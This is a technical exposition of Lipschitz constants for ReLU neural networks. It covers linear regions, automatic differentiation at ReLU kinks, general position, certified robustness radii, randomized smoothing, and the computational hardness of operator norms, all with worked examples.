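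Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in use, no two of them equivalent. Most of the differences don't affect the Lipschitz constant. For example, some authors merge neighbouring activation regions that have the same Jacobian into one linear region, and others count them separately, but the maximum Jacobian norm is the same either way.

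Only full-dimensional activation regions should count. Take a network with one input and the two units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The first is on for x > 0 and the second for x < 0. Both are off only at x = 0, so this single point is an activation region of its own. The matrix product for "both off" is not the Jacobian on any interval of inputs, and including it in the list can give a wrong maximum. Bhowmick and colleagues exclude such regions by using strict inequalities, which require every unit's input to be above or below 0. The "both off" pattern would then need x < 0 and −x < 0, which no x satisfies.

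If the hyperplanes of m units in a single hidden layer are placed at random in n dimensions, they create exactly C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. Ten units on two inputs therefore give 56 regions, out of 1,024 conceivable activation patterns. If there are no more units than inputs, all 2^m patterns occur.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained deeper networks on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count was about half the square of the number of units and changed little during training. For 60 units that is about 1,800 regions, against 2^60 conceivable activation patterns. These counts are of limited help for the full input space, where their bound raises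 the number of units to the power of the input dimension, which is 784 here. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means that an efficient method would also efficiently count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For a large network, the maximum is therefore over a finite list of regions that is too long to enumerate.

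### Automatic differentiation at a kink

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which combines the slopes of individual operations using the chain rule. ReLU has no slope at its kink, where PyTorch and TensorFlow both use 0.

Jordan and Dimakis show what can go wrong with the function

I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Let I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For positive x this is 2x − x, and for negative x it is 2x + (−x), so I(x) = x everywhere and the derivative is always 1. At x = 0, an automatic differentiation library that gives both ReLU terms slope 0 returns 2 instead of 1.

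The error can be positive or negative and of any size. In *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, Kakade and Lee (2018) write the function x, whose derivative is 1, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for which the libraries return a derivative of 0 at x = 0, and as 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), for which they return 10. Setting the slope of ReLU at 0 to ½ would fix all of these examples. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and a slope of s gives it the derivative s² + s, which is 1 only for s ≈ 0.618, so no single slope works for every program.

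Automatic differentiation can also return a value outside the generalized Jacobian where the function has a real kink. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives the example 2·ReLU(x) − ⅓·ReLU(−x), whose slope is ⅓ to the left of 0 and 2 to the right. Its generalized Jacobian at 0 is the interval from ⅓ to 2, but automatic differentiation returns 0.

These failures all occur because the chain rule treats the slopes of different units as independent, even when the units depend on each other. On either side of x = 0, exactly one of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is on, but the library combines their slopes at 0 as if both could be off. Clarke's generalized Jacobian of a sum lies inside the sum of the terms' generalized Jacobians, which may be much larger. Tian and So (2023), in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with |x| − |x|. The function is 0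 everywhere, but adding the generalized Jacobians of its two terms at x = 0 gives the interval from −2 to 2.

Kinks can matter even though they have volume zero. An input drawn at random from the real numbers avoids them with probability 1, but computers use a finite set of numbers, which also has volume zero. A guarantee that holds "almost everywhere" therefore need not hold for any number a computer uses. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) make this point in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* and construct a program whose computed derivative is wrong at every number the machine can represent.

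They also prove that if every unit has its own bias, automatic differentiation with respect to the network's parameters is correct wherever the derivative exists. This result doesn't cover derivatives with respect to the input, which the Lipschitz constant needs. Changing one unit's bias can move that unit through its kink without affecting the other units in its layer, whereas changing the input x can move several units through their kinks at once. For example, an all-black image, with every pixel at 0, puts every unit of a bias-free network at its kink.

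### General position

Jordan and Dimakis deal with the problem by considering every matrix the chain rule could produce. At an input x, they let each unit that receives exactly 0 take any slope from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and collect the resulting matrices. For I at x = 0, these are the numbers 2 − s − t with s and t between 0 and 1, which fill the interval from 0 to 2, whereas the generalized Jacobian contains only 1.

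They then give a condition under which the two sets should agree. The kernel of a unit is the set of inputs at which it receives exactly 0. A network with d inputs is in *general position* if, for every group of k units, the intersection of their kernels is a finite union of flat-sided pieces of dimension d − k. If k exceeds d, the intersection must be empty. With two inputs, for example, each kernel is a line that may bend, two kernels can cross only at isolated points, and no three can share a point. The worked network is in general position, since its two kernels are the lines x2 = −x1 and x2 = x1, which cross only at the origin. The network for I is not, because it has one input and its two kernels intersect, both being the point 0.

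Their Theorem 2 states that for a network in general position, the set of chain-rule answers equals the generalized Jacobian at every input. The main step of the proof shows, by induction on k, that a point on exactly k kernels touches 2^k full-dimensional regions, one for each on/off combination of the k units. If one of the k units, chosen from the deepest layer involved, is left out, the point touches 2^(k−1) regions of the remaining network by the induction hypothesis. In each of these regions, the kernel of the omitted unit is part of a hyperplane. General position ensures that this hyperplane passes through the interior of the region and so cuts it in two. Every combination of slopes 0 and 1 is therefore the activation pattern of a region that touches the point. Combinations with fractional slopes give weighted averages of the Jacobians of these regions, because the matrix product is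 linear in each slope when the others are held fixed.

This argument proves slightly less than the theorem claims. It shows that the chain-rule answers lie inside the generalized Jacobian and include all its corners, but not that they fill it. Consider

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x2 + ReLU(x1)) − ReLU(x1).

In a strictly layered network, x2 and the last term can pass through extra units whose biases keep them active near the origin. The two kernels cross only at the origin, where the chain rule with slopes s for the inner unit and t for the outer one gives the gradient (s(2t − 1), 2t). The four surrounding regions have gradients (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2). The generalized Jacobian contains (−½, 1), the average of (−1, 0) and (0, 2). The chain rule cannot produce this point, because a second entry of 1 requires t = ½, which makes the first entry 0. The generalized Jacobian therefore differs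 from the set of chain-rule gradients, but both give the same Lipschitz constant because averaging cannot raise the largest norm. With a single hidden layer, the slopes never multiply each other, and the theorem holds as stated.

Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost all networks are in general position, meaning that the exceptions have volume zero in the space of weights and biases. Their proof adds units to the network one at a time. A new unit can violate the condition only if its kernel contains one of the finitely many flat pieces where earlier kernels meet, and almost any change to its bias moves the kernel off that piece.

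The proof relies on biases, so it gives no assurance about networks without them, which themselves have volume zero in the parameter space. In fact, every bias-free first layer with more units than inputs violates the condition, because all its kernels pass through the origin. An example with two inputs and three units is

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(−x1).

The three kernels are lines through the origin that cut the plane into six regions, so two of the eight activation patterns, "all on" and "all off", are missing. The largest gradient entry in the six regions is 2, so the Lipschitz constant for ℓ1 perturbations is 2. At the origin, however, the chain rule can also use the "all on" slopes, which give the gradient (3, 0) and a constant of 3.

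Adding tiny biases to put such a network into general position can change its Lipschitz constant. If each of the three units gets the same small positive bias, the lines no longer meet at one point and instead enclose a small triangle around the origin, inside which all three units are on. The Lipschitz constant of the new network is 3, however small the bias. With small negative biases, all three units are off in the triangle, and the constant remains 2.

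General position is sufficient but not necessary for the chain rule to be exact. Tian and So found the exact condition for the loss of a network with one hidden layer, viewed as a function of its weights. Since weights and inputs enter the inner product symmetrically, the condition carries over to inputs. The units at their kink fall into two groups, those with positive output weights and those with negative ones. The chain rule is exact if and only if the spans of the two groups' input weights share only the zero vector, which can be checked with linear algebra. The condition fails for g at the origin because (−1, 0) is a combination of (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the last term of g had a plus sign, the negative group would be empty and the chain rule would be exact, even though three kernels would still meet at one point.

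### The formal Lipschitz constant

A method can overestimate the Lipschitz constant by combining slopes that occur at different inputs, even when the chain rule is correct at every input. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) defines the formal Lipschitz constant as the largest norm of the matrix product when every unit's slope may be chosen freely, whether or not any input produces that combination. For ReLU networks the slopes range from 0 to 1, and the norm is convex in each slope separately, so it is enough to try 0 and 1 for each unit.

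A network with one input shows the difference:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1).

With slopes a and b for the two units, the derivative is a + b, and the formal constant is 2. But the first unit is on only for x > 1 and the second only for x < −1. They are never on together, so the slope of f is at most 1, which is the true constant. This network is in general position because its kernels are the separate points 1 and −1.

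Changing both biases from −1 to 1 gives ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1). Both units are active when x is between −1 and 1, so the true constant is 2. The formal constant is 2 in both cases because it does not depend on the biases. More generally, choosing suitable biases layer by layer can produce any activation pattern near the input 0. The formal constant is therefore the largest global Lipschitz constant that a network with the given weights can have under any choice of biases.

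The formal constant equals the true Lipschitz constant for some networks, including those with one hidden layer whose units have linearly independent weight vectors. In these networks, every activation pattern occurs somewhere in the input space, whatever the biases. The network in the worked example meets this condition. Its formal constant can still be much larger than a local constant, because many units may never switch within a small ball.

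Including extra matrices cannot lower the maximum, so the result is still a valid upper bound, though it may weaken the certificate. Most methods for global bounds can therefore use the formal constant, or relaxations of it that are easier to compute. But leaving out a region can put the result below the true constant and make the certificate false.

Extra matrices can make an exact algorithm return the wrong constant. Jordan and Dimakis's exact algorithm, a mixed-integer program, allows a unit that receives exactly 0 to have either slope. On an interval around 0, it would return 2 instead of 1 for the identity function I, so they assume general position. Sampling can cause a similar error. Splittgerber's algorithm starts with a lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm at a few random inputs, and discards every region that cannot exceed it. If it sampled I at 0, it would start with 2 and discard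 the regions that give the correct answer. Splittgerber notes that the probability of hitting a kink is zero in theory and very small in floating-point arithmetic, and that a program could easily check for it.

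## From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

A single division turns an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant into a certificate. Suppose the network predicts class c at an input x, and let j be another class. Then the margin g(x) = Fc(x) − Fj(x) is positive. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g under the attacker's norm α, called the margin constant for this pair.

A perturbation δ that lets class j catch up makes g(x + δ) zero or negative, so it lowers g by at least g(x). But no perturbation can lower g by more than L · ‖δ‖α. Class j therefore cannot catch up as long as

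‖δ‖α < g(x) / L.

With only two classes, the right-hand side is the certified radius. Weng and colleagues illustrate the argument with a cone. Along any line through x, the graph of g stays between two lines of slope L and −L that cross at x, and the falling line reaches zero at distance g(x)/L. The inequality is strict because the scores may tie at exactly this distance. Weng and colleagues use ≤, which is correct only if ties go to the original class.

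With more than two classes, c must stay ahead of every rival, so the certified radius is the smallest of the pairwise radii:

r(x) = the minimum over j ≠ c of (Fc(x) − Fj(x)) / Lj,

where Lj is the margin constant for c and j. Jordan and Dimakis prove this for an arbitrary input norm. The rival that determines the radius need not be the runner-up. If one rival trails by 2 with margin constant 1, and another trails by 3 with margin constant 3, the pairwise radii are 2 and 1. The class with the lower score is the more dangerous one here, because it can gain on c three times as fast.

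### One constant for the whole score vector

Ten classes form 45 pairs and a thousand classes form 499,500, each with its own margin constant. A cheaper certificate uses a single constant L(α→β) for the whole score vector. Let ei be the list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The margin between c and j is the inner product (ec − ej) · F(x), so a perturbation changes it by

|(ec − ej) · (F(x + δ) − F(x))| ≤ ‖ec − ej‖β\* · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖β ≤ ‖ec − ej‖β\* · L(α→β) · ‖δ‖α.

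The first inequality is the definition of the dual norm, and the second is the definition of L(α→β). Dividing the margin by the two constants gives the radius

r(x) = (Fc(x) − Fj(x)) / (‖ec − ej‖β\* · L(α→β)).

For the usual norms the denominator is the same for every rival, so j can now be the runner-up.

The vector e_c − e_j has one entry equal to 1, one equal to −1 and zeros elsewhere, so its ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 2, √2 and 1. The formula uses the dual of the output norm, so the factor is 2 for an ℓ∞ output norm, √2 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. For a general ℓp output norm, it is 2^(1−1/p).

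Luo and colleagues, Brau and colleagues, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, all state this certificate with the same norm on inputs and outputs. For ℓ∞ perturbations, that convention fixes the factor at 2. Nothing in the derivation requires it, and dropping it can double the radius. The worked network shows this at the input (3, 1), where the scores are 4 and 2 and the margin is 2. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, all three of its constants equal 2:

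| Output norm β | L(∞→β) | Factor | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | √2 | 2/2.83 ≈ 0.71 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1 | 2/2 = 1 |

The margin constant of F1 − F2 is also 2, so the pairwise certificate gives the same radius of 1. No certificate can give a larger radius, because lowering x2 by 1 reaches the point (3, 0), where both scores are 3.

The radius 0.5 is too small because L(∞→∞) allows F1 to fall by 2ε while F2 rises by 2ε. No perturbation near (3, 1) does both, since F1 falls by 2ε only if x1 falls by ε, and F2 rises by 2ε only if x1 rises by ε.

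With two classes, the output norm ℓ1 never gives a smaller radius than ℓ2 or ℓ∞, but with more classes it can. This is because L(α→1) counts the changes in all the scores, although a margin depends on only two. Take a classifier that returns its ten inputs as its ten scores. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, L(∞→∞) is 1, L(∞→2) is √10 and L(∞→1) is 10. Multiplying these by their factors of 2, √2 and 1 gives 2, about 4.5 and 10, and the certified radius is the margin divided by the result. The output norm ℓ∞ therefore gives the largest radius, and its divisor equals the true margin constant, 2. An analyst who can compute all three constants can use the largest of the three radii, since each is a valid certificate.

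### The cross-norm

Jordan and Dimakis designed an output norm specifically for classification. Their cross-norm of a list z is the largest of all the absolute entries |zi| and all the absolute differences |zi − zj|. If z is the change in the scores, then the cross-norm is at least as large as the change in any margin. So a single constant L(α→×), with the cross-norm on the output side, covers all pairs of classes at once and needs no extra factor:

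r(x) = (Fc(x) − Fj(x)) / L(α→×), with j the runner-up.

This radius is never smaller than the three radii in the table. The cross-norm of z is at most ‖z‖1, at most √2 · ‖z‖2 and at most 2 · ‖z‖∞, so L(α→×) never exceeds any of the three denominators. In the worked network, L(∞→×) is 2, so the certified radius at (3, 1) is again 1, the true distance. L(∞→×) is also 2 for the classifier that returns its ten inputs.

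The cross-norm never certifies more than the pairwise margin constants do. One reason is that it applies the constant of the worst pair to every pair. The other is that it includes the single entries |zi|, which penalize scores for moving together. Consider

F1 = 10·x1 + x2, F2 = 10·x1.

The shared term 10·x1 cancels in the margin F1 − F2 = x2, so it does not affect which class wins. The margin's Lipschitz constant under ℓ∞ perturbations is 1. But F1 alone can change by 11ε, so L(∞→×) is 11 and the certificate shrinks by a factor of 11. With the output norms ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, it would shrink by a factor of 21 or 22.

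Jordan and Dimakis include the single entries because the differences alone do not form a norm. The list (1, 1, …, 1) is not zero, but all its differences are. The certificate does not require that only the zero list have size zero, so one could drop the single entries and measure a change in the scores by its largest difference |zi − zj|. The resulting constant equals the largest margin constant over all pairs, which is 1 in the example.

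### Certificates from local constants

Since a certificate for x needs only a local constant, choose a radius R, and let L be a bound on the margin constant over the ball of radius R around x. The earlier argument goes through for perturbations that stay in the ball, and the certified radius is the smaller of two numbers:

r(x) = min(R, g(x) / L).

The cap at R is necessary because the bound L does not apply outside the ball. If g(x)/L is 5 for a ball of radius 1, the certified radius is 1, since the network could be much steeper just beyond the ball.

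At the input (−1, 3), the worked network has scores 2 and 0, so the margin is 2. Under ℓ1 perturbations the global margin constant is 2, which certifies a radius of 1. This constant comes from the region x1 > |x2|, where the margin has gradient (0, 2). No point of that region lies within ℓ1 distance 4 of the input. Within that distance, the gradient is either (1, 1) or (0, 0), so its largest dual norm is 1. With R = 2, the certificate is therefore min(2, 2/1) = 2.

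This is again the true distance to a tie, because lowering x2 by 2 leads to (−1, 1), where both scores are 0. Here the tie extends over a region where both hidden units are off, so the predicted class there depends on how the software breaks ties. Class 2 scores strictly higher only beyond distance 4.

The certificate depends on the choice of R. With R = 1, the cap limits it to 1. Any R from 2 to 4 gives 2. With R = 5, the ball includes part of the steep region, so the local constant rises to 2 and the certificate falls to 1. In general, enlarging the ball raises the cap but can also raise the constant, so the best R is where the cap equals the bound from the constant.

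This form of certificate goes back to Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, the first work to give guarantees tailored to individual inputs. Their theorem covers ℓp perturbations and classifiers whose scores are continuously differentiable. In the notation used here, it certifies the radius

the maximum over R > 0 of min( R, the minimum over j ≠ c of (Fc(x) − Fj(x)) / Lj(R) ),

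where Lj(R) is the largest dual norm of ∇Fc − ∇Fj over the ball of radius R around x. They call this quantity the local cross-Lipschitz constant, a name that has nothing to do with the cross-norm. The proof integrates the slope of the margin along the segment from x to x + δ, as in the earlier proof for smooth functions. Weng and colleagues, who extended the guarantee to ReLU networks, derived the same radius straight from the definition of a Lipschitz constant.

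For linear classifiers, the gradients are constant and the certificate equals the true distance. If inputs must be valid images, the maximum need only be taken over the valid images in the ball, which can lower the constant further.

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that local constants should help because an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp transitions determine the global constant, which applies even to inputs far from any transition, where a local constant can be smaller. In their experiments with ℓ2 perturbations, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than bounds built from the global constants of the separate scores. The local bounds also used differences of scores instead of separate scores, so locality may account for only part of the gain.

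Local certificates take more computation than global ones. Once a global constant is known, certifying a new image takes one evaluation of the network to obtain the margin. A local constant must be computed anew for each image, and often for several values of R. Even an exact local constant does not guarantee an exact certificate. In the worked network, the certified radius equals the true distance because the margin falls at its maximum rate all the way to the tie, which need not happen when the slope varies inside the ball.

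### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

Randomized smoothing certifies robustness without bounding the network's Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of x to class i. Averaging over the noise makes pᵢ a smooth function of x, even where the network's output changes abruptly.

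Let Φ and φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states the key lemma for σ = 1. For general σ, the lemma bounds the ℓ2 norm of the gradient of pi by φ(Φ⁻¹(pi))/σ. If the score of class i is Φ⁻¹(pi), the chain rule multiplies the gradient of pi by the slope of Φ⁻¹ at pi. This slope is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(pi)), which cancels the numerator of the bound. The score's gradient therefore has norm at most 1/σ everywhere, so the score has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ.

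Brau and colleagues complete the derivation in the same way as for any other classifier. Each score changes by at most ‖δ‖2/σ, so the margin between the top class A and the runner-up B changes by at most 2‖δ‖2/σ. Dividing the margin by 2/σ gives

r(x) = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) had established the same radius by finding the worst possible base classifier with the given probabilities. No larger region is certifiable from those probabilities alone. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

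Because Φ⁻¹ is increasing, applying it to the probabilities leaves the predicted class unchanged, but it does change the certified radius. The probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of up to 0.4/σ, so using them directly as scores would certify a radius of only 0.50 in this example, and at most 0.63 even if every noisy copy were classified as A. With Φ⁻¹, the radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1.

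*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also writes the certified radius of a smoothed classifier as a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. It shows that using a bound on the base network's Lipschitz constant never raises the constant of the smoothed scores and can lower it, which enlarges the radius for a given margin.

In practice pA and pB are unknown and must be estimated from samples. As *LipNeXt* (2026) points out, this takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, and the certificate may be wrong with a small probability, typically kept below 0.1%. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared the two kinds of certificate on the same network, which labels every pixel of an image and has a known Lipschitz constant. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy samples per image to certify more than the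 Lipschitz bound did, by which point it was about 2,000 times slower.

Gaussian noise leads to ℓ2 certificates. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, turn the argument into a recipe for other norms: choose a noise distribution, work out the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed scores in the desired norm, and divide the margin by twice that constant. They apply it to two cases:

- **Gaussian noise with a separate standard deviation σi for each input value.** The scores Φ⁻¹(pi) have Lipschitz constant at most 1 when one divides each entry of δ by its σi and takes the ℓ2 norm. The certified region is an ellipsoid, which extends further along the coordinates that receive more noise.
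- **Uniform noise between −λi and λi for each input value.** Shifting an interval of length 2λi by t moves a share t/(2λi) of it outside its old position, so each probability changes by at most half the sum of the |δi|/λi. Twice one half is 1, so the certificate covers all δ for which this sum is at most pA − pB. With equal λi, it is an ordinary ℓ1 certificate.

Eiras and colleagues adapt the noise to each image to maximize the volume of the certified region. But the derivation compares x and x + δ under the same noise, and it fails if the noise changes between them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves a certificate that holds when σ is constant within a ball around the input. This restriction is much like the cap R on a local constant.

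Smoothing can usefully certify only small ℓ∞ perturbations of images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers ℓ∞ perturbations of only about 3 brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues cite several theoretical results according to which, whatever noise is used, the ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of input dimensions.

### Stable predictions and correct predictions

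None of these certificates uses the true label, so they can certify a wrong prediction. For example, a classifier with constant scores that predicts "frog" for every image has margin constants of 0. Its certified radius is therefore infinite at every input, but its accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which Brau and colleagues call certified robust accuracy. It is the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certificates cover perturbations up to size ε in a given norm. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 80 have large enough certificates. Its certified accuracy is 60%. Misclassified images do not count, even if their certificates are large enough.

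For a network with a known global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, we count a test image as certified at radius ε if the score of its true class exceeds the highest other score by more than √2 · L · ε. This excludes misclassified images, for which the difference is negative. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true class must lead by more than about 0.71, which is why such networks are trained for large margins.

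Robust accuracy is the fraction of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, and attacks give an upper bound, since each successful attack removes an image from the count. If attacks on the 100 images above leave 72 correctly classified, the robust accuracy on this test set lies between 60% and 72%. The other 12 of those 72 images are not certified, and a tighter Lipschitz bound or a stronger attack could settle whether they are robust.

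## How the choice of norms decides the difficulty of the computation

All the certificates above need a Lipschitz constant or an upper bound on one. The difficulty of computing it depends on the norms. Some constants can be computed in a single pass over the weights, while others have no fast algorithm under standard assumptions. These differences appear even for a single matrix.

### One matrix

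The nine operator norms of a matrix M require the following work:

| Input norm α | output in ℓ1 | output in ℓ2 | output in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest ℓ1 length of a column | largest ℓ2 length of a column | largest absolute entry |
| ℓ2 | NP-hard | largest singular value | largest ℓ2 length of a row |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest ℓ1 length of a row |

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

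Two of the three hard norms are the same problem in different notation. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, use the identity

‖M‖(α→β) = ‖Mᵀ‖(β\*→α\*),

where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged. The norm of M from ℓ2 to ℓ1 therefore equals the norm of Mᵀ from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. The same identity turns the column formulas in the top row of the table into the row formulas in the last column.

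The hardness of the norms from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 and to ℓ2 comes from the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. Given a graph, it asks for a division of the vertices into two groups such that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Let C be the matrix with one row per edge and one column per vertex, where the row for an edge between vertices i and j has a 1 in column i, a −1 in column j and zeros elsewhere. Describe a division by a list x, with 1 for the vertices in one group and −1 for those in the other. The entry of Cx for this edge is xi − xj, which is 0 if both vertices are in the same group and 2 or −2 if the division cuts the edge. Therefore

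‖Cx‖1 = 2 · (number of cut edges) and ‖Cx‖2 = 2 · √(number of cut edges).

The lists x are the corners of the ℓ∞ box, where norms with ℓ∞ inputs reach their maximum. So ‖C‖(∞→1) is twice the maximum cut, ‖C‖(∞→2) is twice the square root of the maximum cut, and an algorithm for either norm would solve the maximum cut problem. In a triangle, the best division separates one vertex from the other two and cuts two edges, so the norms are 4 and 2√2. With ℓ∞ on the output side, the largest entry of Cx in absolute value is 2 whether one edge is cut or many. This norm therefore does not depend on the size of the maximum cut, so it can be easy to compute.

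In *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, Li, Liu and You (2026) use the same matrix to prove that a Lipschitz constant from control theory is hard to compute. They rely on Johan Håstad's theorem that even approximating the maximum cut within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. It follows that the same limit applies to approximating the norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

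Under ℓ∞ perturbations, measuring the output in ℓ1 can certify twice the radius that measuring it in ℓ∞ does. However, computing the ℓ∞→ℓ1 norm of a large matrix is NP-hard, while the ℓ∞→ℓ∞ norm is just the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

### The formal constant of a two-layer network

A two-layer network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a linear output:

f(x) = u1·ReLU(w1 · x + b1) + … + um·ReLU(wm · x + bm).

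Let A be the matrix whose columns are the vectors ui·wi, and let s be the vector whose entry si is 1 if unit i is active and 0 otherwise. The gradient is then As. For ℓp perturbations, the formal constant is therefore the maximum of ‖As‖q over all vectors s of 0s and 1s, where q is the dual exponent, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This is almost the operator norm of A from ℓ∞ to ℓq, except that the entries of s are 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues remove the difference by writing si = (ti + 1)/2 with ti = ±1. Then As is half of At plus half the sum of all columns of A. Let A′ be A with this sum appended as an extra column. The extra column also gets a sign, but this sign doesn't matter, because reversing all signs at once leaves the norm unchanged. So

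formal constant = ½ · ‖A′‖(∞→q).

For the margin F1 − F2 of the worked network, A has the columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the extra column is (0, 2). With all signs positive, the columns of A′ add up to (0, 4), which has length 4 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. No other choice of signs gives a longer vector in any of these norms, so the formal constant is 2 for all three, as before.

The input side of this operator norm is ℓ∞ because every hidden unit is either on or off, and the possible on/off patterns are the corners of a box. The attacker's norm determines only q. ℓ2 perturbations, which are easy to handle for a single matrix, therefore lead to an NP-hard problem as soon as the network has a hidden layer.

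The correspondence also works in the other direction. The function |a1 · x| + … + |am · x| is a two-layer network, since each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. Its formal constant is the norm from ℓ∞ to ℓq of the matrix with columns a1, …, am, so known results on the difficulty of computing these norms also apply to formal constants.

### Grothendieck's inequality and the approximation factors

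For ℓ∞ perturbations, there is a fast upper bound that is too large by at most a known factor. It comes from writing the norm as a maximum over signs:

‖A‖(∞→1) = the maximum of the sum of all Aij·yi·xj, where every xj and yi is 1 or −1.

We can replace each sign with a vector of ℓ2 length 1, in a space of any dimension, and each product yi·xj with the inner product of the two vectors. The new problem is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Its maximum is at least as large as the original one, because 1 and −1 are unit vectors on a line.

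Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1956 that replacing the signs with unit vectors raises the maximum by at most a constant factor, and that the same constant works for matrices of every size. The smallest such constant is unknown, but it is below 1.783. The matrix W of the worked network, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), shows that the factor can exceed 1. Its norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 is 2. With unit vectors, the maximum for given x1 and x2 is the length of x1 + x2 plus the length of x1 − x2. This sum is largest when x1 and x2 are perpendicular, where it equals 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

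Wang and colleagues conclude that a polynomial-time algorithm can bound the formal Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network to within a factor of Grothendieck's constant for ℓ∞ perturbations. For ℓ2 perturbations, a related inequality gives a factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. Better factors are unlikely, because improving on √(π/2) for the norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is NP-hard, and improving on Grothendieck's constant is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true. That conjecture is unproved but widely used as an assumption in the theory of approximation.

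For other exponents the picture changes at q = 2:

| Perturbations | q | What polynomial-time algorithms can achieve for the formal constant |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ∞ | the exact value |
| ℓp with 1 < p < 2 | above 2 | only factors that grow almost like a power of the network's size |
| ℓ2 | 2 | a factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 |
| ℓp with 2 < p < ∞ | between 1 and 2 | a constant factor |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | Grothendieck's constant, below 1.783 |

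Wang and colleagues take the limit for q above 2 from a hardness result in research on matrix norms. They infer from it that perturbations with p below 2 can be much harder to handle, but p = 1 is an exception. For ℓ1 perturbations, the constant is the largest possible entry of As in absolute value. An entry reaches its largest absolute value when either exactly the units that contribute positively to it are on, or exactly those that contribute negatively. Checking every input this way takes one pass over A. The difficulty therefore doesn't rise or fall steadily with p, because the easiest case, p = 1, is next to the hardest ones.

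### The longest vector in a zonotope

If all output weights are non-negative, the problem has a simple geometric form. Such a network computes a convex function, and the literature calls it an input-convex network. We can absorb each output weight into wi, and we can also set the biases to zero, because Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, note that they do not affect the global constant. This leaves

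f(x) = ReLU(w1 · x) + … + ReLU(wm · x).

Each unit i defines a line segment from the origin to wi. The zonotope Z of the network is the set of all sums of one point from each segment. It is a polygon in two dimensions and a solid with flat faces in three. In the worked network, F1 + F2 has segments from the origin to (1, 1) and to (1, −1), so its zonotope is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1).

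The Lipschitz constant of f for ℓp perturbations is the ℓq length of the longest vector in Z. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, give a short proof for ℓ2, which works for the other norms as well:

1. ReLU(wi · x) is the largest value of λ·(wi · x) for λ between 0 and 1. Adding this up over all units shows that f(x) is the maximum of z · x over all z in Z.
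2. Let R be the greatest ℓq length in Z. If z gives the maximum for x, then f(x) = z · x and f(y) ≥ z · y. So f(x) − f(y) is at most z · (x − y), which is at most R · ‖x − y‖p. The Lipschitz constant is therefore no larger than R.
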